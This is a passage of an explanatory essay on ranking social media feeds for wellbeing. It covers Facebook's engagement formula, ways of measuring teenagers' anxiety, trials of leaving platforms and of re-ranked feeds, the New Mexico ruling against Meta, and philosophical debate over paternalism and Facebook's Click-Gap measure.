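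BuzzFeed and the parties had their own interests in the ranking, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, so the documents don't establish how much anger the formula caused. But the user surveys count directly against the formula's validity. If the points had measured meaningful interaction well, people should have liked feeds with more points better. The formula was also an incomplete measure of friendship from the start, since points for comments don't show whether any two people became closer. In 2021, Stray and colleagues noted that Facebook had published nothing about the change's effect on wellbeing.

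Facebook altered the system several times:

- By the end of September 2018 it had identified 11 countries where it would combine the points with more video, after the change reduced the number of Android users in India.
- In spring 2020, for posts about civic matters and health, it reduced a boost that went to posts likely to draw comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares.
- It cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and planned to cut it to zero around October 2020, along with filtering out deleted comments and comments of a single character.
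- By August 2021 it was expanding tests that put less weight on the chance that someone would comment on or share a political post.

When an employee proposed extending the 2020 fix to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But the employee wrote in a memo on the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", where MSI stands for meaningful social interactions. By then Facebook was protecting the proxy despite evidence that it promoted bad posts. According to a July 2020 document quoted by Metz, staff chose between weights of 0 and 0.5 for the angry face after discussing with the communications team which was "more externally defendable".

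### Measures of anxiety

A company that wanted to reduce anxiety would have at least four ways to measure it. The simplest is to ask people how calm they feel at the end of a session. Answers arrive within minutes, and engineers can gather enough of them to train a model. But calm is temporary, and an exam the next morning may affect it far more than anything in the feed.

A symptom scale covers a longer period. The best known is the GAD-7, a seven-question screening test for generalised anxiety disorder that Robert Spitzer, Kurt Kroenke and colleagues published in 2006. People report how often in the past two weeks they had problems such as being unable to stop worrying. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 21. Totals of 5, 10 and 15 are the cut-offs for mild, moderate and severe anxiety.

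The test identifies people who may need a proper assessment. In the original study, which involved adult patients, a cut-off of 10 caught 89% of those with the disorder and correctly cleared 82% of those without it. If those rates held for 1,000 users, 30 of whom had the disorder, the test would flag about 27 of them, but also about 175 of the other 970. Only around one in eight flagged users would have the disorder, so a company that treated every flagged user as ill would usually be wrong.

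The GAD-7 is also too coarse to measure the effect of one post. In the two weeks it covers, a teenager may see thousands of posts, and school and arguments with their parents may also affect their anxiety. A company could compare average scores between groups randomly assigned to different feeds, but it would still need a model to estimate how much each post contributed.

Clinicians also look at whether someone has stopped avoiding what they fear. Avoidance can maintain anxiety. A 13-year-old who dreads speaking in class stays at home, and the dread goes away within minutes. That relief makes staying at home more likely next time. The teenager never finds out that the class probably wouldn't have laughed, or that being laughed at is bearable. The fear remains, and having to catch up on missed lessons adds to it.

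Exposure therapy reverses this process. The patient faces the feared situation in manageable steps and stays long enough to learn that the expected disaster doesn't happen, or that they can cope if it does. Anxiety often rises at first, so a company that measured only calm after each session would count those early steps as harm. Its feed could end up hiding every post about class presentations or parties, and users would feel better each evening while taking part in fewer activities.

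To measure avoidance, a company would need to ask people which situations they had avoided, or get records such as school attendance, which raises privacy problems. The measure also needs interpretation, because some avoidance is sensible, such as blocking a classmate for harassment. Exposure therapy depends on the patient's agreement, gradual steps and some guidance, so a feed that shows frightening posts at random doesn't provide it.

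A clinical diagnosis is the most thorough measure. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American diagnostic manual requires excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months, along with other symptoms and significant distress or impairment. A clinician can also ask what is causing the worry. But interviews are expensive and the result changes slowly. A teenager can also become much less anxious without a change in diagnosis, so this measure would miss most of the effects a feed might plausibly have.

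### One feed, two definitions of benefit

The choice of measure can reverse the order of posts in a feed. This example uses the same three posts as the earlier one but sets λ to 1, so each post's score is its engagement score plus its predicted benefit, b. All the numbers are invented.

| Post | Engagement | b as calm after the session | Score | b as seeking support over three months | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
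| A, party photos | 0.50 | −0.2 | 0.30 | +0.2 | 0.70 |
| B, living with anxiety | 0.40 | −0.3 | 0.10 | +0.4 | 0.80 |
| C, comedy clip | 0.60 | +0.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |

If benefit means calm, the order stays C, A, B, as it was under engagement alone. The photos (A) may make the user feel left out, and the peer's account (B) may be upsetting, while the clip (C) is a relief. If benefit means seeking support, the order becomes B, A, C. The account may prompt the user to talk to someone, and the photos may remind them of people they could talk to.

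With the support measure, all three posts score 0.60 when λ is 0.5. The posts stay in engagement order when λ is lower, and that order reverses when λ is higher. With the calm measure, no positive value of λ changes the order. A company that chose calm could therefore give wellbeing a lot of weight and still show the posts in the same order.

A company that tests features for a week or two can't wait three months for an answer, so it tends to favour calm. But support-seeking is also an ambiguous measure, because people look for support when they feel worse as well as when they feel able to ask. A feed that made users more anxious could therefore raise the number who seek help, and the company would still need the symptom scale to check that anxiety fell later.

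### Gamed surveys and misleading averages

A valid survey can stop being valid once someone has a reason to influence the answers. A product team can raise the scores by asking about mood right after a funny video. A ranking model trained on the answers may learn to put cheerful clips wherever a survey is likely to appear, even if nobody intended it. Some of the most distressed users will also have left the app and won't receive the survey.

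Users can game a survey too. A 15-year-old who discovers that reporting anxiety leads to a more restricted feed, or to a message to a parent, has a good reason to report feeling fine. The company would then record a fall in anxiety even if users felt no better.

As a precaution, the company could give an established wellbeing scale to a random sample of users, including people who have stopped using the app, and never train the ranking model on their answers. Stray argues that established measures have the advantage that experts have deliberated over them at length. Staff could still choose whichever established scale made the product look best, unless they had to name it before seeing the results.

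The average score can rise while some users are harmed, even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose a change to the feed raises the scores of 90% of users by 0.1 and lowers the scores of the other 10% by 0.7. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = +0.02, so a company looking only at the average would launch it.

Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story, describes how Meta researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year, then manually sampled what each of them saw on Instagram over three months. The researchers looked for posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types, or related to disordered eating or negative body image. These posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of what the others saw. The average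 across all the teenagers, weighted equally, is about 4.7%, which doesn't describe either group.

The study could not establish cause and effect. The posts may have made some teenagers feel worse, but teenagers who already felt bad may also have sought them out, and the recommender would then have shown them more. Either way, a company that tracked only the average would have missed the group that most needed attention. It would also have had trouble finding the posts, because Meta's existing screening tools were built to catch violations of its rules and missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" material.

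### Sensitive Aggregate Content

A court order now contains one definition of this kind. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that a federal judge in California signed the consent judgment between Meta and a group of states on 26 August 2026. The judgment defines Sensitive Aggregate Content, which includes fitness accomplishments and first-person accounts of mental distress. A classmate's post about their first 10-kilometre run would count as a fitness accomplishment, and post B would probably count as an account of distress.

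The definition has no effect until an operative clause attaches a duty to it, and the same definition could support very different duties. A company might have to keep such posts out of recommendations, cap the number a teenager sees in a session, or space them out. The word "aggregate" suggests that the concern is accumulation, which fits a cap or spacing better than a ban.

In June 2026, Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* announced a test of limits on how many posts teenagers see in one go about subjects such as nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety. Meta wrote that such posts "can be helpful" but should be balanced with other types of content. The posts don't break Meta's rules, as Engadget's *Instagram tests new limits* notes, but they may do harm in large quantities.

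Meta's advisory council on eating disorders and body image had urged Instagram to show teenagers less body-focused material, warning that it could cause or worsen dissatisfaction with their bodies. That warning gives some support for limiting a stream of fitness posts, but much weaker support for limiting accounts of anxiety, which might frighten one reader and persuade another to ask for help.

The scoring formula also can't limit repetition, because it gives each post its own b regardless of what came before. Suppose post B, an account of living with anxiety, has a benefit of +0.4 if it is the first such post a user sees and −0.1 if it is the fifth in a row. With λ at 1, its score falls from 0.80 to 0.30, and it drops from first to last. The designers can build the effect of repetition into the model or apply a simpler rule in the last pass over the list. Either way, they have to decide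 how many posts are too many, over what period, and whether a friend's post counts the same as a stranger's.

That last decision could affect friendship as well as anxiety. If a close friend wrote post B, it may be the only sign that the friend is struggling. A cap that counted it as the fifth anxiety post of the evening could hide it from the person best placed to reply.

Mistakes in sorting posts are another likely drawback. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, examined two such mistakes in *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025). One Instagram user had shared a personal account of an eating disorder to educate others. Another, who identified as a mental health professional, had advised on how to talk to people who look underweight. Automated systems flagged both, and Meta removed the entire first post and one image from the second. When the users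 appealed, the first reviewers found nothing wrong, but the images failed to load for the next reviewers and the removals stood. Meta restored the posts only after the Board took up the cases.

Those users at least knew that their posts were gone. If a feed shows a post to fewer teenagers, its author may never find out and so won't know there is anything to appeal. The Oversight Board was also concerned about reduced visibility and concluded that Meta's systems shouldn't prevent helpful posts about eating disorders and recovery from reaching their audience. In its sample of more than 18,000 such posts, over half encouraged people to share material or join awareness events, and most of the others described personal experience. The Board's argument about visibility concerned posts that only adults could see, so it doesn't settle how often a 13-year-old should see posts on these subjects.

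A company could try to reduce the loss by limiting repetition only for teenagers who seem vulnerable. It would then have to infer from their behaviour who might have an eating or anxiety disorder, which is intrusive and often mistaken. In their work on human values in recommenders, Stray and colleagues ask what should happen if the inference is right, the person wants to see dieting videos, and research indicates that the videos are bad for them. A uniform limit avoids guessing who is ill, but it also applies to teenagers the posts would have helped.

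## What trials show about feeds and young people's wellbeing

A company that limits how many posts about anxiety every teenager sees overrides what some of them would choose. If it does this for their own good, it needs reason to expect that they will benefit. The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned teenagers to different rankings and tracked their anxiety for months. Most researchers have instead studied people who leave a platform or spend less time on it, or used surveys to compare heavy and light users. A few trials have changed the feed itself, including a large one on adults.

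### Leaving a platform

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report the largest experiment on leaving social media. They recruited 19,857 American users of Facebook and 15,585 of Instagram, all aged 18 or over, who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. After the election, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time".

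The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Positive numbers are improvements. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if leaving had no effect.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| All three answers combined | 0.060 (p < 0.001) | 0.041 (p = 0.016) |
| Happier | 0.064 (p < 0.001) | 0.044 (p = 0.030) |
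| Less depressed | 0.039 (p = 0.018) | 0.026 (p = 0.156) |
| Less anxious | 0.028 (p = 0.110) | 0.024 (p = 0.205) |

Leaving Facebook seems to have helped a little on average. The Instagram result is less certain, because adjusting for the 61 outcomes the researchers tested raised the p-value for the combined answers to 0.14, above their threshold of 0.05. Anxiety improved least on both platforms, and chance could explain the improvement on either one.

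The average improvement across the three questions and both platforms was 0.038 steps on the five-point scale. That could mean that about four people in a hundred moved up one step, say from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often", and nobody else changed, or that some people improved a lot and others got worse. A review of 419 trials found that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, roughly four to seven times as much. A benefit of 0.04 or 0.06 standard deviations could still matter across millions of people, but most individuals probably wouldn't notice it.

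The most relevant result for teenagers concerns women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 standard deviations after leaving Instagram (p = 0.002, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.18). This fits the widespread worry about Instagram and girls, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and the differences between the four groups defined by age and sex fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). The age pattern was the opposite on Facebook, where people over 35 benefited more from leaving. If the effect of age can reverse between two platforms with the same owner, results for 20-year-olds are a poor guide to the effects on 13-year-olds.

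People who left Instagram in the experiment spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the study mostly compares Instagram with those apps rather than with life without social media. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. Because participants lost the whole platform, including their friends' posts, the results can't show how much of the effect came from the ranking.

### Limiting teenagers' time

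Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes a study, commissioned by the British government, of restrictions on social media use by 13- to 17-year-olds. Researchers held 309 interviews with young people and their parents, then asked families to try one of three restrictions during May 2026: a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app, no access between 9pm and 7am, or no social media apps at all. A fourth group changed nothing. The restrictions covered apps including Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram, but not WhatsApp or YouTube.

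Many participants reported sleeping and concentrating better and feeling calmer, usually after a bad-tempered first week. Many also felt cut off, particularly without the Snapchat groups where their friends made plans. The night-time curfew was the easiest to enforce, and its participants reported better sleep most consistently. Families found the 15-minute limit hardest to keep, partly because it interrupted conversations.

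The study can't establish that the restrictions caused any of this. Restrictions were assigned partly by preference, and some participants switched to a different one. The month included a school holiday with good weather, and nobody checked what participants reported against their phones. Savanta presents the results as exploratory. It also points out that these teenagers were restricting themselves while their friends were not, which probably made them feel more left out than a rule for everyone would. For the same reason, studies of individual families are a weak basis for predicting the effects of a national rule such as Australia's minimum age of 16.

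A trial in Bradford, in northern England, should provide much better evidence. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a public register of trials, describes a plan to randomly assign whole year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 at 10 to 12 secondary schools. In half of the year groups, an app will limit social media to one hour a day and block it from 9pm to 7am for six weeks. The other pupils will install the same app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils will report on a questionnaire designed for children. Because classmates will face the same limits, fewer pupils should be the only one missing from a group chat.

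The trial has no results yet, but Lightfoot and Lewer (2026), in *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*, expect them in spring or summer 2027. Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial* puts the planned sample at 4,000, which is large but may still be too small. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. With 2,000 in each group, the smallest effect this trial could reliably detect is about 0.09 standard deviations. Assigning whole year groups reduces its precision, though measuring anxiety at the start recovers some of it. If limits help pupils only as much as leaving Instagram helped adults, the trial could easily miss the effect.

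### Changing what the feed shows

Trials that alter the feed while people keep using it come closest to testing ranking for wellbeing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 adults around the 2024 American election. A browser extension reordered, removed or added posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity. Another did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage.

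Together, the five rankings reduced hostility towards the other political party by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the platforms' usual ranking, but the researchers found no effect on wellbeing. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations, p < 0.01). That result came from two of the rankings, one that added news and one that replaced political posts with posts that challenge stereotypes of each party. Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts people valued.

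Four of the five rankings aimed to reduce polarisation and one to increase knowledge of the news. None targeted wellbeing, so the trial doesn't show that a ranking designed for wellbeing would fail. It may also have missed small effects, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and the final survey drew only 3,739 responses. Still, the trial gives reason not to assume that a less hostile feed will make people feel better.

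In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result from a smaller experiment on 664 desktop users of the same three platforms. For a random part of the group, they hid posts and comments that software rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.25). Scores on the GAD-7 anxiety test rose by 0.7 points out of 21, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points.

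The researchers also hid a similar share of randomly chosen, non-toxic posts from some of the control group, and this had no effect on mental health. So the harm probably didn't come from gaps in the feed. They favor the explanation that people lost touch with what others around them were saying and arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big creators. The harm was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users follow topics more than friends.

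One trial of 664 people isn't enough to conclude that hiding hostile posts harms people. Small trials that find a significant effect often overestimate it, and Stray and colleagues found no overall harm to wellbeing in their larger trial, where one of the five rankings demoted similar posts. It is also unclear what the result means for teenagers. A 13-year-old's feed may contain many posts from classmates, so filtering could be isolating. But hiding a classmate's bullying may have a very different effect from hiding an adult's insults about politics. At the least, a company shouldn't assume that b, the predicted benefit in the ranking formula, is negative for every unpleasant post.

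Other researchers have tested feeds that rely less on data about the user. In a two-week experiment with 612 people in the European Union, Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) found that turning off TikTok's personalisation reduced problematic use. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which people with a less personalised TikTok feed used the app less and had more control over their use, but enjoyed it less. These results are useful to a designer whose target is self-control. They don't show that people became less anxious, and a hedonist would count the lost enjoyment as a loss of wellbeing.

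In 2016 Instagram replaced its chronological feed with an algorithmic one. Mandile's *The Dark Side of Social Media* used a long-running Dutch survey to compare Instagram users with people who used only other platforms, before and after the change. Depression increased among the Instagram users relative to the others. This comparison is valid only if depression would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups, which is doubtful if, for instance, Instagram's users were younger. Even if the estimate is right, it is for a switch to ranking by engagement and doesn't show what ranking for wellbeing would do.

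### Surveys and the dispute over causation

Surveys cover many more minors than trials do. In 2023, New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 17% more likely than other students to have symptoms of anxiety, 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court gave these figures, without margins of error, in its ruling in the state's case against Meta, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

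Such differences could arise because social media makes teenagers anxious, because anxious teenagers spend more time on it, or because something else, such as trouble at home, causes both. Researchers can adjust only for the causes they have measured. Allcott and colleagues applied the standard survey methods to their own data, and the estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions.

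The court heard a much stronger claim from Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science. Ward estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Estimates of this kind are called attributable fractions, and a simple version of the calculation shows what they assume. Let e be the share of children exposed to social media, and let r be how many times more likely a concern is among exposed children than among the others. Then:

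attributable fraction = e(r − 1) / (1 + e(r − 1))

If 80% of children are exposed and r is 1.33, the fraction is 0.264/1.264, or about 21%. These inputs are invented, and Ward also adjusted for other factors in the survey. The formula counts all the excess risk as caused by social media. If half of it arose because anxious children use social media more, r − 1 would be half as large and the fraction would fall to about 12%.

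The court accepted Ward's analysis and found in August 2026 that Meta's platforms were a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis and had contributed substantially to it. It also relied on population trends, internal Meta documents, and testimony from school leaders and a psychiatrist who treats children in the state. Meta's experts testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The court thought their approach was too restrictive and considered the evidence as a whole.

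The federal government had taken a similar position in May, when the surgeon general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the *Surgeon General’s Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026). The post of surgeon general was vacant at the time, as The Star's *A vacant surgeon general’s office issues a warning about screen time* (2026) reports. HHS acknowledges that it didn't carry out a systematic review, that most of the evidence is observational and that the findings are mixed. It argues that there is still "sufficient evidence of potential harms" to act now, because children can't wait for the research to be complete. Among other things, it wants technology companies to eliminate recommendation algorithms designed to maximise screen time.

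Other reviewers have been more cautious. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, concluded in a December 2023 report that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The New Mexico court cited that report on the benefits of social media and on other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health, such as poverty, isolation and gun violence. Savanta, summarising the research in July 2026, writes that nobody has definitively established a causal link, but several lines of evidence increasingly point to small, consistent negative associations.

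The disagreement is partly about how much proof is needed. Under New Mexico's jury instructions, which the court used as a guide, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, as long as it is a significant link to that harm. A public health agency may reasonably act on less evidence than a scientist would want to call a question settled. The two sides are also discussing different things. The court considered notifications, lost sleep and contact with sexual predators as well as ranking, while HHS considered screens of every kind.

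A small average effect can also hide serious harm to some people. New Mexico had about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024, so if 1% of them were seriously harmed, that would be nearly 2,000 teenagers. Ward's estimates are harder to reconcile with the trials, because they imply that about a fifth of young people with mental health concerns have them because of social media. The trials are a reason to suspect that the surveys overstate the harm, but they don't refute Ward's estimates, since they mostly involved adults and lasted weeks, while a teenager may use social media for years among friends who all use it too.

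Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms, testified that Meta could build wellbeing goals more closely into its ranking and measure value over longer periods. His testimony is evidence that Meta could try a wellbeing target, but neither it nor the court's findings about harm show that the target would help users.

### How users explain the effects of their feeds

Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, held seven workshops in 2024 to ask 21 adults how they thought their feeds affected them. The participants were aged 18 to 55 and reported having depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. They placed their experiences on a board by how often each happened and how it affected their wellbeing, then designed a platform they thought would be better for them.

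Participants had their own theories of cause and effect, but they often couldn't connect what they did on the platform with what the feed showed them next or how they felt afterwards. The researchers call this entanglement. For instance, someone might watch a video about panic attacks because they want advice, because it upsets them and they can't look away, or because a friend made it. A recommender that records only viewing time can't distinguish these reasons, and the user can't tell which of their actions led to the next ten videos. In their own designs, participants asked for ways to explain why they had engaged with something, to control how much they consumed and to tell the feed directly what they wanted.

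Teenagers describe similar mixed effects in the University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, which draws on interviews in which 27 people aged 14 to 19 shared their real TikTok and Instagram feeds. A 14-year-old said that funny TikTok videos helped when they were upset, while a 15-year-old enjoyed scrolling but felt bad afterwards about the wasted time. A survey at the end of a session might record both as satisfied. The paper argues that policy should address repeated exposure to the same kind of content. Limits on posts about fitness or anxiety are based on the same concern.

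These accounts are good evidence of what people find distressing and a useful source of ideas about which rankings to test. They are weaker evidence about causes, because people can be wrong about why they feel bad, and the workshop participants themselves found the reasons hard to identify.

### What a direct test would require

To test a wellbeing target for minors, researchers would randomly assign some teenagers to a feed with the benefit term and others to the same feed without it. Assigning whole schools would be better than assigning individuals, because a change in one teenager's feed can affect what their friends post and see. The trial would have to follow participants for months and use the safeguards described earlier, such as naming the scale in advance and surveying people who had left the app.

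By the rule of thumb above, such a trial would also need about 6,400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and more if whole schools are assigned together. That would be difficult for a university but not for a large platform. Meta, for example, tested its survey-based ranking of videos on more than 10 million users. Getting proper permission from teenagers and parents would be harder, as would persuading a company to publish a result that might embarrass it.

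None of the studies described above ranked minors' feeds for a named wellbeing target and measured that target over months, so they provide no direct evidence that such ranking works. Companies may have run trials like this without publishing them.

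## When ranking for a user's own good is paternalism

Suppose a company ran such a trial on adults and found that its wellbeing term reduced anxiety. A 40-year-old user could accept the result and still object that the company was being paternalistic, because it had no right to decide how anxious she should be. Philosophers disagree about what paternalism is and whether it is always wrong.

### Three definitions

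The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if:

- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
- the other person has not consented, and
- the only reason for the act is a belief that it will make the other person better off, or promote their interests or values.

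Dworkin's clear examples of interference include force, lying, imposing conditions on people, and withholding information they have a right to. He leaves harder cases open, such as whether a wife limits her husband's liberty if she hides her sleeping pills from him because he may be suicidal. As for the second point, keeping an act secret from someone means acting without their consent.

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, who write on the ethics of algorithms, think an act can be paternalistic without interfering with anyone. In their example, Molly worries about her friend Ray, who gets distracted while cooking and has no smoke alarm. She expects him to refuse if she offers to buy one, so she buys it first and then gives it to him. Ray can leave it in its box, but they think Molly has still been paternalistic. They use the philosopher Shane Ryan's definition, under which people act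 paternalistically when they act regardless of what they think someone wants, and do so just because they judge that it may advance that person's good.

This definition covers gentler acts than Dworkin's does, and perhaps too many. Under it, a driver acts paternalistically by stopping at a red light purely for a pedestrian's sake, if the driver would have stopped regardless of what the pedestrian wanted. Donohue (2023) gives this example in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*.

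Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, holds that some matters are properly a person's own to decide, and calls these the person's sphere of legitimate agency. Her definition of paternalism, quoted in full in Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), is roughly that A is paternalistic towards B if A substitutes A's judgement for B's on a matter within B's sphere, on the grounds that A's judgement is in some way better. Shiffrin doesn't require A to be acting for B's welfare.

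To apply Shiffrin's definition, you have to know which matters belong to whom. Dworkin would rather define paternalism without moral terms if possible, so that people with different moral views can agree on whether an act is paternalistic. But his definition doesn't fully avoid moral terms, since people have to agree on what information a person has a right to before they can say whether withholding it is interference.

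### Soft paternalism, hard paternalism and nudges

The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge. If we can't warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist thinks we may hold him back until we find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist thinks we must let him, while a hard paternalist thinks we may sometimes stop him.

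Feeds raise the same question, because impulse may keep people scrolling longer than they would like. After an hour, an app could ask whether the user wants to carry on. A soft paternalist could accept this, since it checks whether the scrolling is voluntary. Only a hard paternalist could defend closing the app after the user says yes. A hidden wellbeing weight is difficult to justify as soft paternalism, because the app keeps applying it without asking the user.

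Philosophers also distinguish interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. A weak paternalist would correct only the means. If a user wants to be asleep by eleven but keeps losing track of time, the feed could show fewer long videos after ten. A strong paternalist would also override some ends, and might demote political quarrels for a user who enjoys them and sees nothing wrong with that.

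The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that steering people for their own good can leave their liberty intact. They define a nudge as a feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive". A cafeteria can put healthy food at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension scheme that they are free to leave. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because every option remains, and paternalistic because it promotes people's good as they see it. They add that the cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, so any arrangement will influence people's choices.

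A wellbeing feed that is on by default, with an obvious off switch, would fit this description. People do opt out of such defaults when they notice and dislike them, as most Instagram users did when the app hid the number of likes. They are less likely to notice a change in ranking. Such a change isn't a nudge if users can avoid it only by leaving the app where all their friends are, because Thaler and Sunstein exclude arrangements that make other choices very costly or difficult.

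Dworkin doubts that nudges are paternalistic, since a warning label doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. He thinks "benevolence" would describe them just as well. But he takes seriously the objection that many nudges exploit bad reasoning. The pension default works because people tend to stick with the existing setting, so employees may end up saving without having seen a reason to save. Dworkin considers that a loss, but one that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

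### The dispute over Click-Gap

In April 2019 Facebook began to demote some links using a measure called Click-Gap, which compares the clicks a website gets from Facebook with those it gets from the rest of the internet. Suppose a newspaper and a site that invents stories each get 90,000 clicks from Facebook, but the newspaper gets 900,000 from elsewhere and the other site gets 5,000. Facebook would rank the second site's links lower because, unlike the newspaper, it depends on Facebook for most of its clicks. The measure is only a proxy for false news, because it doesn't test whether stories are true. Donohue accepts that it may also demote good articles and favour mainstream publishers over small ones.

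Facebook applied Click-Gap to everyone, including people who would have preferred the old ranking, and said it wanted users to be better informed. Rubel, Castro and Pham conclude that this was epistemic paternalism, meaning paternalism that aims to improve what people know or believe, and they are in favour of it. In *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, they argue that changes of this kind could burst at least some "epistemic bubbles", such as feeds so personalised that they leave out relevant sources.

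Their justification considers everyone Click-Gap affects. Users could still post and follow whatever they liked. Most people want accurate beliefs, so those who come to believe fewer false claims about vaccines would endorse their new beliefs on reflection. A committed opponent of vaccines probably wouldn't be persuaded by such a slight change. Publishers of false stories lose some of their reach, but they can still post, and their interest in spreading misinformation matters little compared with the harm to people who fall ill. The three philosophers conclude that everyone affected could reasonably endorse Click-Gap, and that such policies should be a permanent part of the internet.

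Donohue also defends Click-Gap, but denies that it was paternalistic. Rubel and his co-authors count a company as paternalistic only if it acts *just because* it expects to benefit users, and Facebook very likely had business reasons too. Facebook's research also suggested that users wanted to see less of this content, so it may not have ignored their wishes.

Donohue thinks this easy escape shows what is wrong with the definition. She imagines a company called MetaE, whose ethics committee is trying to avoid paternalism. The committee could advise MetaE to stop caring about its users and make the same change purely out of self-interest. That advice would be absurd, since we should want technology companies to care more about their users. If the aim is to avoid only unjustified paternalism, Donohue asks why anyone should bother to work out whether Click-Gap is paternalistic. She also thinks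 paternalism is justified only within certain relationships, most plausibly a caregiver's with a child, and that a company isn't its users' caregiver.

Donohue, like Shiffrin, thinks the wrong in paternalism is making a decision that belongs to someone else. She can rightly make her young son wear a coat when it is −9°C outside, but she would usually be overstepping if she insisted on a blue coat when he wanted the red one, even for his own good.

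She argues that the order of a feed belongs partly to the company, partly to its users and partly to society. Her reasons are that Facebook affects what a large share of the population believes, that its users depend on it for contacts they can't get elsewhere, and that they helped make it a success. She offers these only as tentative support. She doubts that each user has a strict right to opt out of changes, because no earlier version of the feed has any special moral standing and opting out could defeat a measure against false news. She concludes that users have no complaint against Click-Gap itself, but can complain that they have too little control over their own feeds and no collective say in the algorithm.

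Donohue is right that wanting to help people doesn't make a change to their feed wrong. But a company may still be paternalistic when it keeps to matters it has a right to decide. In an example from Groll, Fatima is damaging her hearing at loud concerts, and her friend Rob hides the keys to his own car so that she can't drive to one. Rob has a right to refuse to lend his car, but many people would still call hiding the keys paternalistic. Groll argues that competent adults have a right not to have others act solely or overridingly for their good without their authorisation. On this view Rob wrongs Fatima to some extent, although a strong enough reason could justify hiding the keys.

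Donohue could answer that Fatima's hearing is her own business even though Rob owns the car. But a user could also say that her mood is her own business, no matter who owns the feed.

### Moods and friendships

Part of Donohue's argument clearly applies to wellbeing. If a company learns that autoplaying videos makes people miserable, it has a good reason to stop and shouldn't need a commercial one as well. But Click-Gap was easier to defend than a feed that tries to change an adult's mood or friendships.

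Click-Gap protected other people, so letting users opt out could undermine it. Someone who shares a false story about vaccines, for example, may cause a stranger to fall ill. But if a user opts out of a feed designed to calm her down, usually nobody else is worse off, so one of Donohue's two reasons for doubting a right to opt out no longer applies.

People also agree much more about wanting true beliefs than about how they want to feel. A woman whose husband has died may want to read other widows' accounts of grief, even though they make her cry. A feed optimized for calm might show her comedy clips instead. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, finds it hard to see what makes epistemic paternalism distinctively epistemic. If she is right, Click-Gap was easier to justify because nearly everyone shares its aim. A wellbeing target with equally wide support, such as not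 losing sleep to an app, could then be justified in the same way.

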